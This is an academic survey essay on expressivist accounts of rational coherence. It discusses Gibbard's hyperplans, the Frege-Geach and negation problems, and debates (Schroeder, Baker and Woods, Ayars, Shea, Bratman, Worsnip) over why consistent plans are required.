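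Morton also raises a worry that doesn't depend on strange hyperstates. He argues that many plans are responses to a planner's limitations, and that people would plan very differently if they were less limited. Yalcin makes a related point about intentions, following Michael Bratman, whose work on planning influenced Gibbard. People need intentions partly because they can't keep reconsidering the pros and cons as the facts change. For example, a woman may plan to carry an umbrella every day because she doesn't want to check the forecast each morning. Her plan fits into many complete plans, but someone who had already settled what to do in every kind of weather would have no use for it. So a complete plan may be a poor guide to how limited people should plan, even if being able to extend a plan to a complete one is a good test of consistency.

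### What hyperplans represent

Yalcin suggests separating the formal model from Gibbard's interpretation of it. Gibbard treats worlds and hyperplans as maximally opinionated states of mind and takes disagreement between states of mind as basic. For him, to believe that grass is not green is to disagree with believing that it is green, and he has no further explanation of why the two beliefs conflict. Mark Schroeder objects that this leaves too much unexplained. Gibbard wishes he had a deeper explanation, but says that his opponents rely on an unexplained notion of truth: "It's a thieving world, and I'm no worse than the others."

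Yalcin prefers to treat worlds as ways things might have been, and to say that two beliefs conflict because no world fits both. He argues that an expressivist can do this and still deny that there are normative facts, because no hyperplan is the correct one. On this reading, the plans in the umbrella case conflict because no hyperplan can both require the umbrella and permit leaving it in the same circumstance. A hyperplan assigns only one set of permitted options to each circumstance.

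Gibbard replies that impossibility in thought differs from inconsistency. A man who knows no chemistry can believe that he is drinking water and deny that he is drinking H₂O. No possible world fits what he thinks, but he isn't confused in the way that Linda is when she believes that she both is and isn't a bank teller. Gibbard thinks his opponents need worlds that are conceivable but not really possible to tell these cases apart, and that they can't say which worlds those are without relying on facts about thought. Yalcin thinks there are ways around this, and that at worst the two interpretations are equally good. Either way, the pairs give the structure of inconsistency, but if Gibbard is right, they don't explain it without already assuming that some thoughts conflict.

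Gibbard's hyperplans represent what a person permits herself, not which of the permitted options she picks, and Yalcin argues that one set of pairs can't represent both. This restriction matters for a man who intends to spend all of Saturday in Lisbon and all of it in Oslo, and who thinks either trip would be okay. His judgments are consistent, since many hyperplans permit both options, but he has picked both trips, and his intentions conflict.

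We can represent this conflict with what Gibbard calls strategies, which are hyperplans that permit exactly one option in each circumstance. Four of the nine umbrella hyperplans are strategies. No strategy includes going to both cities, so the man's intentions are inconsistent in the same formal sense. But the inconsistency is in what he has picked, and an account of what he permits himself would miss it. An expressivist who wants to explain the requirement on intentions therefore also needs a model of decisions.

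### Learning something new

In the pair model, learning a fact means excluding the pairs that don't fit it. Yalcin thinks this gives the wrong result for some judgments about what to do. In one example, Holmes thinks that he might still catch a train and that he ought to pack. He then learns that it is too late and concludes that he needn't pack. If every pair he had left open required packing, excluding some of them couldn't leave him with pairs that permit him not to pack. The model therefore implies that he has gone back on something he thought earlier. But he seems only to have learned a fact, without changing his views about what to do in various situations.

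Yalcin proposes making hyperplans depend on the agent's information instead of the actual state of the world. This fits Gibbard's point that a planner must be able to tell situations apart. Investors can't follow the plan "buy low, sell high" because they can't tell when a price is low. Similarly, if the woman with the umbrella can't tell whether it is raining, she can't follow a plan to take it only in rain. A hyperplan would have to permit the same options in both worlds, and only three of the nine hyperplans do.

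If hyperplans depend on information, she has to plan for knowing that it is raining, knowing that it is dry, and not knowing which. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 hyperplans. Some of them require her to take the umbrella when she doesn't know and permit her to leave it when she knows that it is dry. If she accepts one of these, then looks out of the window and sees that it is dry, she can keep the same plan and stop thinking that she ought to take the umbrella. Her earlier and later judgments don't conflict, because they respond to different information.

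Gibbard accepts this proposal for Holmes's judgments about what he himself ought to do now. But he thinks Watson's judgments about Holmes still require pairing information with hyperplans, because Watson may be unsure what Holmes knows. Gibbard also stresses that Holmes is in a different situation after the news than before it. Holmes can plan for both situations in advance, so Gibbard agrees that Holmes's plans needn't change when the news arrives.

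The two still disagree about "if it's too late to catch the train, I needn't pack", which Holmes can accept before he hears the news. Yalcin evaluates it by adding "it's too late" to what Holmes currently believes. This produces a body of information according to which it is too late and Holmes doesn't believe it is. Holmes could never have exactly this information, for much the same reason that Morton couldn't complete his opinions by adding to them. Yalcin concludes that people can think about what to do given information that no one could have, and that such thinking is hard to explain in terms of the states of fully decided planners. Gibbard says he doesn't see why this follows.

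## Does the account find inconsistency in the right places?

Gibbard identifies which judgments conflict by counting pairs of worlds and hyperplans. A critic may suspect that he set up the count to give the answers he wanted, and even someone who trusts the method may doubt some of its results.

The suspicion goes back to the Frege-Geach problem. Bex-Priestley and Gamester, in *Sidestepping the Frege-Geach Problem*, describe it as the difficulty of explaining how moral sentences contradict and entail one another, given the states of mind that expressivists think those sentences express. Suppose a woman says, "If taxation is wrong, tax collectors ought to resign." She isn't expressing disapproval of taxation, and she may have nothing against it. But if she later accepts that taxation is wrong, she can validly conclude that tax collectors ought to resign. The argument works only if "taxation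 is wrong" means the same on its own as it does after "if". Expressivists therefore can't explain what "taxation is wrong" means just by pointing to the disapproval people express when they say it on its own.

### Three places for "not"

The word "not" causes trouble for expressivists even in simple sentences, as Nicholas Unwin argued in papers of 1999 and 2001. The sentence "Jon thinks that murder is wrong" has three places for a "not". If Jon's thought is just disapproval of murder, the expressivist's version has only two.

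| What Jon thinks | In terms of disapproval |
|---|---|
| Jon thinks that murder is wrong | Jon disapproves of murder |
| Jon does not think that murder is wrong | Jon does not disapprove of murder |
| Jon thinks that murder is not wrong | ? |
| Jon thinks that not murdering is wrong | Jon disapproves of not murdering |

An expressivist can't explain the judgment that an act is not wrong as an absence of disapproval, because someone who has never considered the question doesn't disapprove either. *Expression and Guidance in Schroeder's Expressivist Semantics* sets out the same difficulty for Gibbard's plans. If "I ought to go" expresses a plan to go, "I ought not to go" expresses a plan not to go. But "it is not the case that I ought to go" can't express a plan not to go, since the speaker may think that going is fine. Nor can it express the lack of a plan to go, since someone with no opinion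 lacks one too.

James Dreier has stressed the difference between being indifferent and being undecided. A donkey that thinks either bale of hay is okay to eat has made up its mind, while one that hasn't looked at the bales yet is undecided, even though neither thinks it ought to eat the left one.

Gibbard's pairs do keep these states apart. In the umbrella example, each state of mind leaves open a different set of the 18 pairs:

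| What she thinks about taking the umbrella now | Pairs left open |
|---|---|
| She ought to take it | 6 |
| She ought to leave it | 6 |
| Either is okay | 6 |
| It is not the case that she ought to take it | 18 − 6 = 12 |
| No opinion about anything | 18 |

Denying that she ought to take the umbrella is compatible with 12 pairs, 6 that require leaving it and 6 that permit either taking or leaving it. So the denial differs both from thinking that she ought to leave it and from having no opinion.

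Gibbard can also say something about the missing state. Eriksson (2022), in *Disagreement and inconsistency*, quotes his suggestion that to tolerate an option is to treat it as eligible for picking, and to disapprove of it is to treat it as ineligible. If Jon thinks murder is not wrong, he treats it as eligible, which takes more than not having thought about it.

In *Being For* (2008), Mark Schroeder objects that Gibbard in effect lists the states of mind that "murder is not wrong" has to conflict with, without explaining why it conflicts with them. Ayars (2022), in *Deciding for Others*, thinks that Gibbard's definitions give the right results for a single person's judgments, but agrees that they need a separate account of what it is for one state of mind to disagree with another.

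### One attitude, inconsistent contents

Schroeder thinks expressivists should appeal only to the kind of conflict we find between contradictory beliefs. Someone who believes both that grass is green and that it is not has the same attitude towards two contents that can't both be true. Schroeder calls this A-type inconsistency. Intentions work similarly, but wondering does not, since it isn't incoherent to wonder both whether grass is green and whether it is not.

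Disapproving of murder and tolerating it are different attitudes towards the same thing. Schroeder calls a conflict between such attitudes B-type, and he thinks there are no good examples of it outside the theories that rely on it. In his view, an expressivist who assumes that disapproval and tolerance conflict has assumed what they had to explain.

His own solution is to put more structure into the attitude. He posits a single attitude called "being for", whose object is always something one might do or feel:

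- "Murder is wrong" expresses being for blaming for murder.
- "Murder is not wrong" expresses being for not blaming for murder.
- "Not murdering is wrong" expresses being for blaming for not murdering.

Every "not" now has a place in the account. The conflict between "murder is wrong" and "murder is not wrong" is also A-type, because the two sentences express the same attitude, toward blaming in the first case and toward not blaming in the second.

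Moral sentences can contradict ordinary ones. For example, "Jack is not poor" contradicts "Everyone is either wicked or poor, but Jack is not wicked". If all inconsistency is A-type, the two sentences must express the same attitude, so the belief that Jack is not poor must be a case of being for something. Schroeder develops a theory on which it is, but he concedes that many people will take this consequence as a refutation of expressivism.

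Being for also helps least with judgments about what makes sense, which matter most to an account of rationality. *Expression and Guidance* notes that Gibbard could copy Schroeder's solution for "wrong", because he analyses wrongness in terms of whether anger at an act makes sense. A plan to be angry about murder has a second place for "not", just as being for blaming does. The gap remains for "makes sense" itself, and Schroeder doesn't say what one would be for in judging that something makes sense. But someone who calls the pizza diner's preferences irrational is withholding this general kind of endorsement.

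### Clashes between different attitudes

Baker and Woods (2015), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Explain Inconsistency*, reply that A-type inconsistency is no better understood than the other kind. A person can coherently fear both that Malachi escaped and that he did not, so something must distinguish belief from fear. Schroeder calls belief "inconsistency-transmitting", but this only names the difference. The fact that beliefs represent the world doesn't explain it either, because suppositions also represent the world but don't conflict in this way, while intentions do conflict but don't represent anything.

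Baker and Woods sketch two explanations of what makes attitudes clash. The first, which follows Donald Davidson, is that attitudes clash when we can't make sense of a person who has all of them. The second, which draws on David Velleman's work, is that attitudes clash when they are certain to prevent one another from fulfilling their functions. A belief's function is to fit the world, and an intention's is to direct action. To be cautious, Baker and Woods count a combination as a clash only if it fits both descriptions.

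Both explanations also apply to many clashes that are not A-type. (Baker and Woods call all of these B-type, which is broader than Schroeder's definition.) They give several examples:

- A person who prefers pizza to no pizza is perfectly coherent, though the two contents contradict each other. Someone whose preferences run in a circle is not, and it is unclear what she wants most.
- Steve is certain that the United States had a first president, doubts very much that it was George Washington, and doubts very much that it was anyone else. Bob is confident about the same first president and confident that it was Washington. Bob and Steve have attitudes towards the same three propositions, but only Steve's clash.
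- Someone intends to do two things and believes that she can't do both. Her intentions clash only because of the belief.
- A man both likes and dislikes, all things considered, the shoes his partner bought him. Shoes can't contradict each other, so the clash can't come from the contents.
- A grandmother who disapproves of dancing and also of not dancing is mean-spirited but coherent. If she approves and disapproves of dancing, she is not coherent.

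One could turn the circular preferences into contradictory beliefs by treating each preference as a belief that one thing is better than another. Baker and Woods reply that pizza may be better than ice cream in one respect and worse in another. The beliefs contradict one another only if every preference ranks its objects in the same respect, which Baker and Woods doubt is true of people's preferences.

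They also object to Schroeder using one of his own claims. Schroeder accepts that intending to do something conflicts with believing that one won't do it. Since he allows only A-type conflicts, which hold between attitudes of the same kind, he treats belief and intention as the same kind of attitude. But if that argument worked, it would work for realists too, and everyone would have to give up the ordinary view that believing and intending are different. It is easier to accept that different kinds of attitudes can conflict.

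This seems right, and it matters beyond the dispute about negation. The man who intends to go to both Lisbon and Oslo has two intentions and a belief. Someone who fails to intend the necessary means has an intention, a belief and a missing intention. The diner has three preferences. If only A-type conflicts were legitimate, all of these requirements would be suspect on any account.

Still, Baker and Woods call both of their explanations incomplete, and they disagree about which is better. So Gibbard can treat the clash between forbidding an option and permitting it as a familiar fact, but he hasn't explained it, and nobody has yet shown why it would be a fault in someone to have both attitudes.

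### Conflicting sentences without conflicting minds

Explaining logical inconsistency as a clash of attitudes may also treat some consistent claims as inconsistent. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining" sounds contradictory, and anyone who sincerely said it would have conflicting attitudes. But both halves could be true together. Mark van Roojen used this example from G. E. Moore to argue that expressivists can't equate contradiction with a clash of attitudes.

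Baker and Woods respond that logical inconsistency is a property sentences have because of their form. "Murder is wrong" and "murder is not wrong" are logically inconsistent because anyone who understands "not" can tell that they express clashing attitudes, without knowing which attitude "wrong" expresses. But one has to know what "believe" means to see the problem with the sentence about rain. Realists need a similar distinction to explain why "this is water, but it is not H₂O" isn't a logical contradiction.

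One remaining question is how both halves of "It's raining, but I don't believe it is" can be true. If Frank says this, Lou can reply "that's true" without a conflict in his own mind, because he is only agreeing that it is raining and that Frank doesn't believe it. Anyone who agreed that murder both is and isn't wrong would have such a conflict.

Eriksson grants that Baker and Woods can explain why attitudes clash, but denies that this explains why sentences are inconsistent. For example, Jack asserts that grass is green, and Julia says "Grass is not green" as a premise in an example of an invalid argument. She is only supposing it, and Jack could suppose it too while still believing the opposite, so their states of mind don't disagree. But their sentences are still inconsistent. Similarly, a man who says "murder is not wrong" to make a point in an argument isn't expressing tolerance of murder,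 and nobody could call him insincere for not tolerating it.

Eriksson gives a counterexample to a claim an expressivist might make, that two sentences are inconsistent if people *can* use them to express attitudes that disagree. A speaker can use "I believe that grass is green" to express the belief that grass is green, which disagrees with the belief that it is not. But that sentence is consistent with "grass is not green", since the speaker may be wrong. It doesn't help to say instead that inconsistent sentences *typically* express disagreeing beliefs, because they are always inconsistent, whatever the speaker is doing with them. Eriksson sees this as another form of Geach's point that a proposition may occur "now asserted, now unasserted, and yet be recognizably the same proposition".

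The objection is serious for expressivism as a theory of what sentences mean, but less serious for an expressivist account of coherence. Believing one thing while supposing the opposite isn't incoherent, so an account based on clashing attitudes is right about Jack and Julia. Yalcin's reading of the pair model may also help explain why the sentences are inconsistent. If worlds and hyperplans are not states of mind, the contents of Julia's supposition and Jack's belief can have no world-hyperplan pair in common, whatever attitude each of them takes. Gibbard can't explain the inconsistency this way as long as he treats disagreement between states of mind as basic.

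### Inconsistency as impossibility

Some expressivists hoped to avoid these difficulties by adding an ordinary belief to every moral judgment. On a simple version of this hybrid view, a woman who thinks that stealing is wrong disapproves of acts that fail to maximise happiness and believes that stealing is such an act. If she also thinks that stealing is not wrong, she has two contradictory ordinary beliefs.

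Bex-Priestley and Gamester think this doesn't explain enough. Hybrid expressivists don't want "stealing is wrong" to be true whenever the woman's belief about happiness is true, since she may have the wrong moral theory. But then, even if her two beliefs can't both be true, that is no reason to think the two moral judgments can't both be true.

Their own proposal starts from the usual definition, on which sentences are inconsistent when they can't all be true together. This makes inconsistency a modal notion, one about what is possible. They regard it as bedrock that lying can't be both wrong and not wrong, and don't try to explain why. Instead, they ask what state of mind someone is in when she *thinks* that it can't be both. They call this a sidestep, because expressivists similarly explain what it is to think something wrong instead of what wrongness is.

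One answer they consider appeals to an ideal adviser. To think that lying can't be both wrong and not wrong is to approve of certain qualities in an adviser, and to believe that nobody with those qualities would think that lying is both. Suppose those qualities include consistent ordinary beliefs. On the hybrid view, an adviser who judged lying both wrong and not wrong would have inconsistent ordinary beliefs, so no ideal adviser would make both judgments. Anyone who wants consistent advisers is therefore committed to thinking the two judgments are inconsistent.

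Bex-Priestley and Gamester acknowledge that this depends on a satisfactory expressivist theory of what "possible" means. They also concede that being committed to believing something doesn't normally make it true, though they suggest this should worry expressivists less than it worries realists.

The argument is also limited as an account of rational coherence. It begins with people who already rule out contradictory ordinary beliefs, so it extends that coherence requirement to new cases without explaining it. It also concerns the person who judges that two things are inconsistent, so it could explain what the diner's critic is thinking but not what has gone wrong with the diner.

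### Decisions for other people

Even if expressivists may appeal to clashes between attitudes, they still have to show that the clashes occur where people are incoherent. The hardest cases involve judgments about what other people should do.

Suppose a woman says that Mary should leave her marriage, and her friend disagrees. On Gibbard's account, the woman plans to leave if she is in Mary's position, and her friend permits herself to stay in that case. Ayars objects that this isn't a disagreement, since each plan is about what the planner herself would do. Similarly, if one person says "I'm happy" and another says "I'm not", no single person could accept both, but the speakers don't disagree. Ayars also thinks that Gibbard gets the subject wrong, because the two friends are talking about Mary and not about themselves, just as the belief that Zoe is nervous is about Zoe and not about how the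 believer would feel in her place.

Ayars proposes that to judge that Mary should leave is to decide *that Mary leave*. A decision, in her sense, is the state that ends deliberation. It is distinct from an intention, though when things go well it leads the right person to form one. She compares a passenger, who reads the map and settles which way the car should go, with the driver, who is the only one able to steer.

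People do sometimes decide for others in this sense. A diner may ask a friend who knows the menu to choose for him, and she may say, "You should get the burrito." Suppose only one burrito is left, and she then orders it for herself. He could fairly complain that she had said *he* should get it. Ayars concludes that decisions for different people must be jointly realisable, just as one person's decisions for herself must be.

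A rational egoist thinks that each person should do what is best for themselves, even when two people can't both get what is best for them. Ayars's view implies that the egoist is incoherent, not just wrong.

### Ann and Bob

Shea (2024), in *Why Plan-Expressivists Can't Pick up the Moral Slack*, argues that Ayars finds incoherence where there is none. In the Lonely Aunt case, Bob has promised to visit his great-aunt in a nursing home this weekend. The home allows her only one visitor. Bob is selfish and unreliable, and his sister Ann knows he has booked a luxury getaway. Bob should visit, but because he won't, Ann should visit.

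Ann can think both that Bob should visit and that she should, though she knows they can't both do it. Deciding to go herself doesn't make her think that Bob no longer should. But on Ayars's view, her two judgments are decisions that can't both be carried out, so she is incoherent.

Once Ann learns that Bob won't go, she can conclude that she should visit, not just that she should visit *if* Bob doesn't. She still thinks that Bob should visit. The conditional judgment alone would create no conflict, because Bob can visit while Ann has a plan to visit if he doesn't. Shea also describes the circumstances in full, up to the moment when Bob boards his flight, to show that the two judgments are about the same situation. Bob should visit because he promised, and Ann should visit because he is going to break his promise.

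Gibbard avoids this problem because one hyperplan can require a visit both in Bob's position and in Ann's. In the same way, he could allow two thefts of a single dose of antidote. The feature that Ayars criticises, that each plan is a plan for the planner, protects Gibbard here.

But Shea thinks it makes another kind of judgment hard to explain. "John and Jim should pass the exam" can mean that passing is something they should both do. "Ann and Bob should both visit" is false in this sense, even though each of them should visit. It would still be false if the home allowed two visitors but the aunt found two at once overwhelming. Gibbard can explain the judgment that each should visit by combining a plan for being Ann with a plan for being Bob. To explain the judgment about what they should do jointly, he seems to need a plan for being Ann-and-Bob, but there is no such person. Treating a pair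 as a team doesn't help, because John and Jim are supposed to pass separately.

### Claire

Shea's other case, Sick Uncle, concerns one person, so Gibbard can't answer it by separating two people's positions. Claire's uncle is in hospital and needs company. She can drive there and visit him, or stay at home and phone him, but she can't do both. A visit would be better than a call. But Claire hates hospitals, and whenever she drives to this one she ends up having a massage at the spa next door. She isn't addicted to massages and nothing compels her to have one, so she could visit him, but she won't.

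Claire should visit her uncle, and it also seems that she should stay at home and phone him. Whether she really should do the second depends on a dispute in ethics:

- Possibilists hold that a person should do something exactly when it belongs to the best course of action open to her. Claire's best course is to drive to the hospital and visit, so she should do that, and it is false that she should stay at home and call.
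- Actualists compare what would happen if she did the thing with what would happen if she didn't. If Claire didn't call, she would drive to the spa and her uncle would hear from nobody, so she should call. A visit would also be better than what would happen without one, so she should visit.

Actualists therefore accept two judgments that Claire can't jointly satisfy. In Gibbard's model, every hyperplan that fits "Claire should visit" permits her only to visit, and every hyperplan that fits "Claire should stay at home and call" permits her only to stay at home and call. No hyperplan fits both judgments, so actualists contradict themselves. Ayars gets the same result, because nobody can coherently decide both that Claire visit and that she stay at home.

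Shea objects that a theory of what "should" means ought not to settle whether possibilism is true. Many philosophers find possibilism implausible. Suppose a man always loses his temper in faculty meetings, though he could control it. Possibilists have to say that he should attend and stay calm, but it seems that after enough outbursts he should stay away.

The planning theories rule out the combination of the two judgments, but this doesn't quite establish possibilism. Someone who thinks only that Claire should stay at home and call has a consistent plan, and possibilists would disagree with her. Gibbard can make this view more attractive, because hyperplans cover each moment of choice separately. One hyperplan can require Claire to stay at home now and also to visit her uncle if she ever finds herself outside the hospital. But anyone with this plan must deny that Claire should set out and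 visit him now. Shea regards it as uncontroversial that she should, and anyone who agrees is left with the possibilist's answer.

A defender of Gibbard could say that only one of the actualist's judgments is meant to guide action. Benjamin Kiesewetter gives a reason to think so. He holds that people should intend to do what they judge they ought to do, and that rationality can't commit anyone to conflicting intentions. Stephen White replies that it can if the person is already irrational. Claire is, since she will foreseeably fail to do what she thinks she ought to do. Shea sides with White, but says that her objection doesn't depend on his being right. If Gibbard needs Kiesewetter's principle, his theory still rests on a disputed view about what people ought to do.

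Shea also considers a repair that makes plans relative to sets of options. Claire should visit when choosing among everything she could do, but should stay at home and call when choosing from a set that leaves out the visit. Only plans for the same set of options would have to be jointly realisable, so actualists would be coherent. Shea takes no position on whether expressivists should adopt this repair. She points out that they would have to choose between a theory that allows actualism and one that doesn't, and would no longer be neutral about ethics.

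### Giving up joint realisability

Ayars has stood by her requirement in later work. *Normative Disagreement for Expressivists* (Bernard 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Leeds, discusses an example from *An explanation of the essential publicity of practical reasons* (Ayars 2024). Someone judges that Aisha should climb Kilimanjaro and that they themselves should prevent her from climbing it. Ayars thinks this sounds incoherent, and counts her ability to explain why in favour of her view. For some games, she suggests that people who seem to judge that each competitor should win really judge that each should *try* to win, which both can do.

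Bernard is not convinced, because a poker player may judge that his friend ought to raise and that he himself ought to get his friend to fold. He may even want the fold *because* raising would be his friend's best move. These judgments can't both be carried out, but the player isn't confused in holding them.

Núñez has argued that expressivists face a general difficulty here. As Bernard explains it, if a judgment about what Caesar should do is a plan for oneself, expressivists can allow that different people ought to pursue conflicting goals, but they can't explain the disagreement between two people who are discussing what Caesar should do. If the judgment is an attitude towards Caesar's own conduct, they can explain the disagreement, but it then looks incoherent to judge that different people ought to pursue conflicting goals. Gibbard's account has the first problem and Ayars's has the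 second.

Bernard's solution keeps Ayars's decisions but drops joint realisability as the test of disagreement. On this proposal, normative judgments disagree when they can't jointly produce the states of mind they are supposed to produce in a particular person. The poker player's judgments don't disagree, because one is supposed to guide his friend's intentions and the other his own. The proposal also seems to get Lonely Aunt right. "Bob should visit" would work by leading Bob to form an intention, and "Ann should visit" by leading Ann to form one. Both could form these intentions even though the nursing home would turn one of them away.

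The same test doesn't seem to resolve Claire's case. Both of the actualist's judgments are about her, so both would have to shape the intentions of one person, who can't sensibly intend both to drive to the hospital and to stay at home. An expressivist who wants to allow both judgments would still need something like Shea's separate sets of options.

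## Why should an agent keep its plans consistent if no fact says that it must?

A man who intends to spend all of Saturday in Lisbon and all of it in Oslo has conflicting intentions on any account. Saying that he is at fault for having both makes a further claim. Gibbard's answer is that no complete plan fits everything the man has in mind. This describes the conflict more exactly, but someone could accept the description and still ask what is so bad about having conflicting intentions.

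Many philosophers answer by citing a requirement. Fogal, in *Rational Requirements and the Primacy of Pressure*, compares this to the law. Running a red light is illegal because a law forbids it. Without that law, it might still be reckless, but it wouldn't break any rule. On the view Fogal describes (and rejects), incoherent people are likewise irrational because they break a rule of rationality. A realist, unlike an expressivist, can add that it is a fact that everyone ought to follow the rule.

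Some conflicts between attitudes are not faults. Michael Bratman told Stanford News that he could wish to be a millionaire and also wish not to spend much time earning money (*Humans make plans to gain autonomy over their lives, Stanford scholar says*). In *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency* (2016), he asks why conflicting plans should be any different, and notes that inconsistent intentions can sometimes seem the better way to pursue one's ends.

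Bratman's 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* describes a man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows that the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but he wins a prize for hitting either. Trying for both gives him the best chance of winning. Bratman concludes that the man doesn't strictly intend to hit either target, although he is trying to hit each. A sceptic can reply that he does intend to hit both, and that there is nothing wrong with that.

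One proposal is that inconsistent plans are a fault because they involve inconsistent beliefs. Gilbert Harman observed that, roughly, people who intend to do something think that they will do it, which is why it sounds like a joke to say that you needn't save for old age because you plan to win the lottery. If Harman is right, the traveller believes that he will be in Lisbon all day, that he will be in Oslo all day, and that he can't do both, and at least one of these beliefs is false. But, as Elijah Millgram explains in a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman replies that people can be wrong about what they intend. A traveller who doesn't realise that he still plans to be in Oslo may have consistent beliefs about where he will be, even though his plans are inconsistent. The proposal also raises the same question about belief, since it doesn't explain why inconsistent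 beliefs are a fault.

### What plans do

Bratman's planning theory starts from people's limited time and attention. Millgram gives the example of Timna, who plans to spend the next couple of hours studying for an exam. Having settled this, she doesn't need to think about going to the gym, seeing a film or taking a restaurant shift. Her plan is partial, so she still has to work out the means, such as where to study and what to read first. The plan also restricts which means she can choose. If a friend offers her a quiet desk an hour away, she can dismiss the offer without weighing its merits.

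Bratman calls this restriction a filter of admissibility. A summary of his 2018 book, *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, lists the norms that guide such thinking:

- Consistency: a person's intentions must be ones that she could carry out together, if her beliefs are true.
- Agglomerativity: if she intends one thing and intends another, she should be able to combine them into an intention to do both.
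- Means-end coherence: she must intend the means that she believes her ends now require.
- Stability: she should not keep reopening what she has settled.

Agglomerativity matters for the traveller because each of his intentions is consistent on its own. A person who never had to combine intentions could keep both of his without noticing the conflict.

But plans are useful largely because people do combine them. The man's plan to go to Lisbon on Saturday rules out anything that would keep him away from Lisbon, including the trip to Oslo, and his plan to go to Oslo rules out the trip to Lisbon. If he treated both plans as settled, he would have no options left for the day. Someone who only wishes to visit both cities doesn't have this problem, because wishes don't rule out options.

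This suggests a functional answer, like the explanation of clashes that Baker and Woods drew from Velleman's work. If a state didn't tend to give way in such a clash, and didn't lead the man to book one flight and forget the other, it would be hard to say what made it a plan and not a daydream. The explanation uses only facts about how this kind of mental state works.

### A disposition to give way

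Worsnip's *What is (in)coherence?* (2018) turns a similar thought into a definition. A combination of attitudes is incoherent if and only if it is partly constitutive of those attitudes that anyone who has them is disposed, under conditions of full transparency, to give up at least one. Not intending something counts as an attitude for this purpose. Conditions are fully transparent when the person knows and consciously believes that she has the attitudes, without deceiving herself or keeping them in separate compartments of her mind, though she doesn't have to think of them as incoherent. The disposition has to be part of what it is to have the attitudes, so a combination isn't incoherent just because everyone happens to find it uncomfortable.

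Suppose a woman knows that her friend's partner is cheating. She intends to tell her friend herself, and she believes she can do so only by phoning today. She might still never form the intention to phone, perhaps because she dreads the conversation and avoids thinking about the deadline and her intention at the same time. But suppose she says that she absolutely intends to tell her friend, that phoning today is the only way, and that she has no intention of phoning. Worsnip thinks we would take this as a joke. If she were sincere, she wouldn't really intend to tell her friend, though she might wish to.

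Worsnip treats preferences similarly. In his example, a philosopher has a free Saturday. He would rather work on his article than volunteer at a homeless shelter, because he can stay in his pyjamas and see nobody. He would rather volunteer than watch television, because putting television first would be callous. And he would rather watch television than work on the article, because he is tired and the article isn't a moral duty. He can have all three preferences as long as he compares the options two at a time. Worsnip thinks that if the philosopher looked at all three together, he would feel pressure to change something. If he changed nothing, his attitudes would be desires that each favour an option in some respect, not preferences all things considered.

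On this account, coherence helps people understand one another. If Tim intends to drink a beer and walks to the fridge, an observer will conclude that he believes there is beer in it. She can conclude this even if he has no good reason to drink beer and is missing a child support hearing. But she has to assume that his intentions and beliefs fit together, because otherwise she could just as well conclude that he thinks the fridge is empty and the beer is in the garage.

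Worsnip takes no position on whether anyone has reason to be coherent. He points out that Victorian etiquette and Mafia morality have real requirements, which people can be right or wrong about, even if those requirements give nobody a reason to do anything. Those requirements depend on convention, whereas on his account coherence requirements depend on psychology, so he can describe them without first deciding whether they are normative.

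The definition may look circular, because it explains incoherence by the nature of certain attitudes and explains those attitudes partly by a tendency to avoid incoherence. Worsnip answers that we can describe the tendency without mentioning coherence, for example by saying that people who notice that they intend two things they believe are incompatible tend to drop one of them.

### How much incoherence is left?

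If people with clashing plans always gave one up, nobody would have clashing plans, and there would be no fault to explain. Worsnip's account allows for a lot of incoherence, because people are often unaware of their own attitudes or don't consider them together. The traveller, for example, may have agreed to the Lisbon trip in March and the Oslo trip in May.

Weakness of will is harder to accommodate. A person can have it clearly in mind that she ought to give most of her earnings to charity and still not intend to give anything. Worsnip doesn't want to call her coherent or say that she is confused about what she thinks. He proposes that incoherence comes in degrees, depending on how strong the disposition to give way is. In weakness of will, that disposition is weak enough for something to block it. He is inclined to think that nobody could knowingly sustain some other combinations, such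 as intending an end without intending the means, but he would count a view that allowed exceptions there too as a version of his own.

Fogal also thinks that coherence comes in degrees, and that all the supposed strict requirements have counterexamples. For example, someone who believes one thing, and believes that a second thing follows from it, seems strictly required to believe the second. But if she also believes that she has been given a drug that ruins her reasoning, it isn't clear that she does anything wrong by not believing the second thing. Fogal proposes instead that attitudes exert a kind of pressure on each other. This pressure can be strong or weak, and other attitudes can oppose it. The idea suits plans well. Michelle, who can afford to visit nineteen cathedrals but plans to visit twenty because she expects one to be closed, is under some pressure to revise her plans, but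 her expectation removes most of it. Fogal leaves open whether anyone has reason to yield to the pressure.

The harder case for Worsnip is someone who sees a clash clearly and is content with it. He discusses the dialetheist, a philosopher who holds that some contradictions are true and who may sincerely report believing both a claim and its negation. Worsnip replies that people can misreport their own beliefs. Every theory of belief implies that some people do, including some with sophisticated theories of their own. He adds that a critic who finds the dialetheist easy to understand will probably deny that she is incoherent.

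This reply is a little too convenient. Whenever a critic describes someone who calmly keeps clashing attitudes, Worsnip can say that she doesn't really have those attitudes or that they don't clash. Gustafsson's coffee drinker, who prefers less sugar whenever she can't taste the difference, can describe the whole circle of her preferences and give a sensible reason for each. It seems strained to say that she has no preferences about coffee. If she has them and would happily keep them, Worsnip has to say that circular preferences are not always incoherent.

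Fink attacks the definition more directly in *What (in)coherence is not*, arguing that it can't assess every combination of attitudes and that it counts people as incoherent merely for having a single attitude. By 2021 Worsnip himself was making the more modest claim that all and only incoherent combinations have this property, so that we can use it as a test for incoherence. In *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, Fullhart and Martinez propose instead that attitudes are coherent, roughly, when and because it is logically possible for all of them to fit the world together. If they are right, calling the traveller incoherent means only that his attitudes can't all fit the world, and we still have to explain why that is a fault.

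The functional answer doesn't need a perfect definition of incoherence. It is enough that plans which never gave way to one another would be useless as plans, and that people who notice a clash among their plans usually resolve it. But this explains why planners are mostly consistent without showing that they ought to be, or giving grounds for criticising a particular lapse. A planner can have a few clashing plans and still be a planner, just as a clock can lose a minute a day and still be a clock. If someone's states clashed openly and never gave way, the answer implies that those states weren't plans, but not that the person should have had plans instead.

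### Planning to be consistent

An expressivist can accept all of this and explain the word "ought" separately. When someone says that the traveller ought to be consistent, she expresses a plan about plans. She plans not to keep two intentions that she believes she can't carry out together, whatever her situation, including that of being the traveller.

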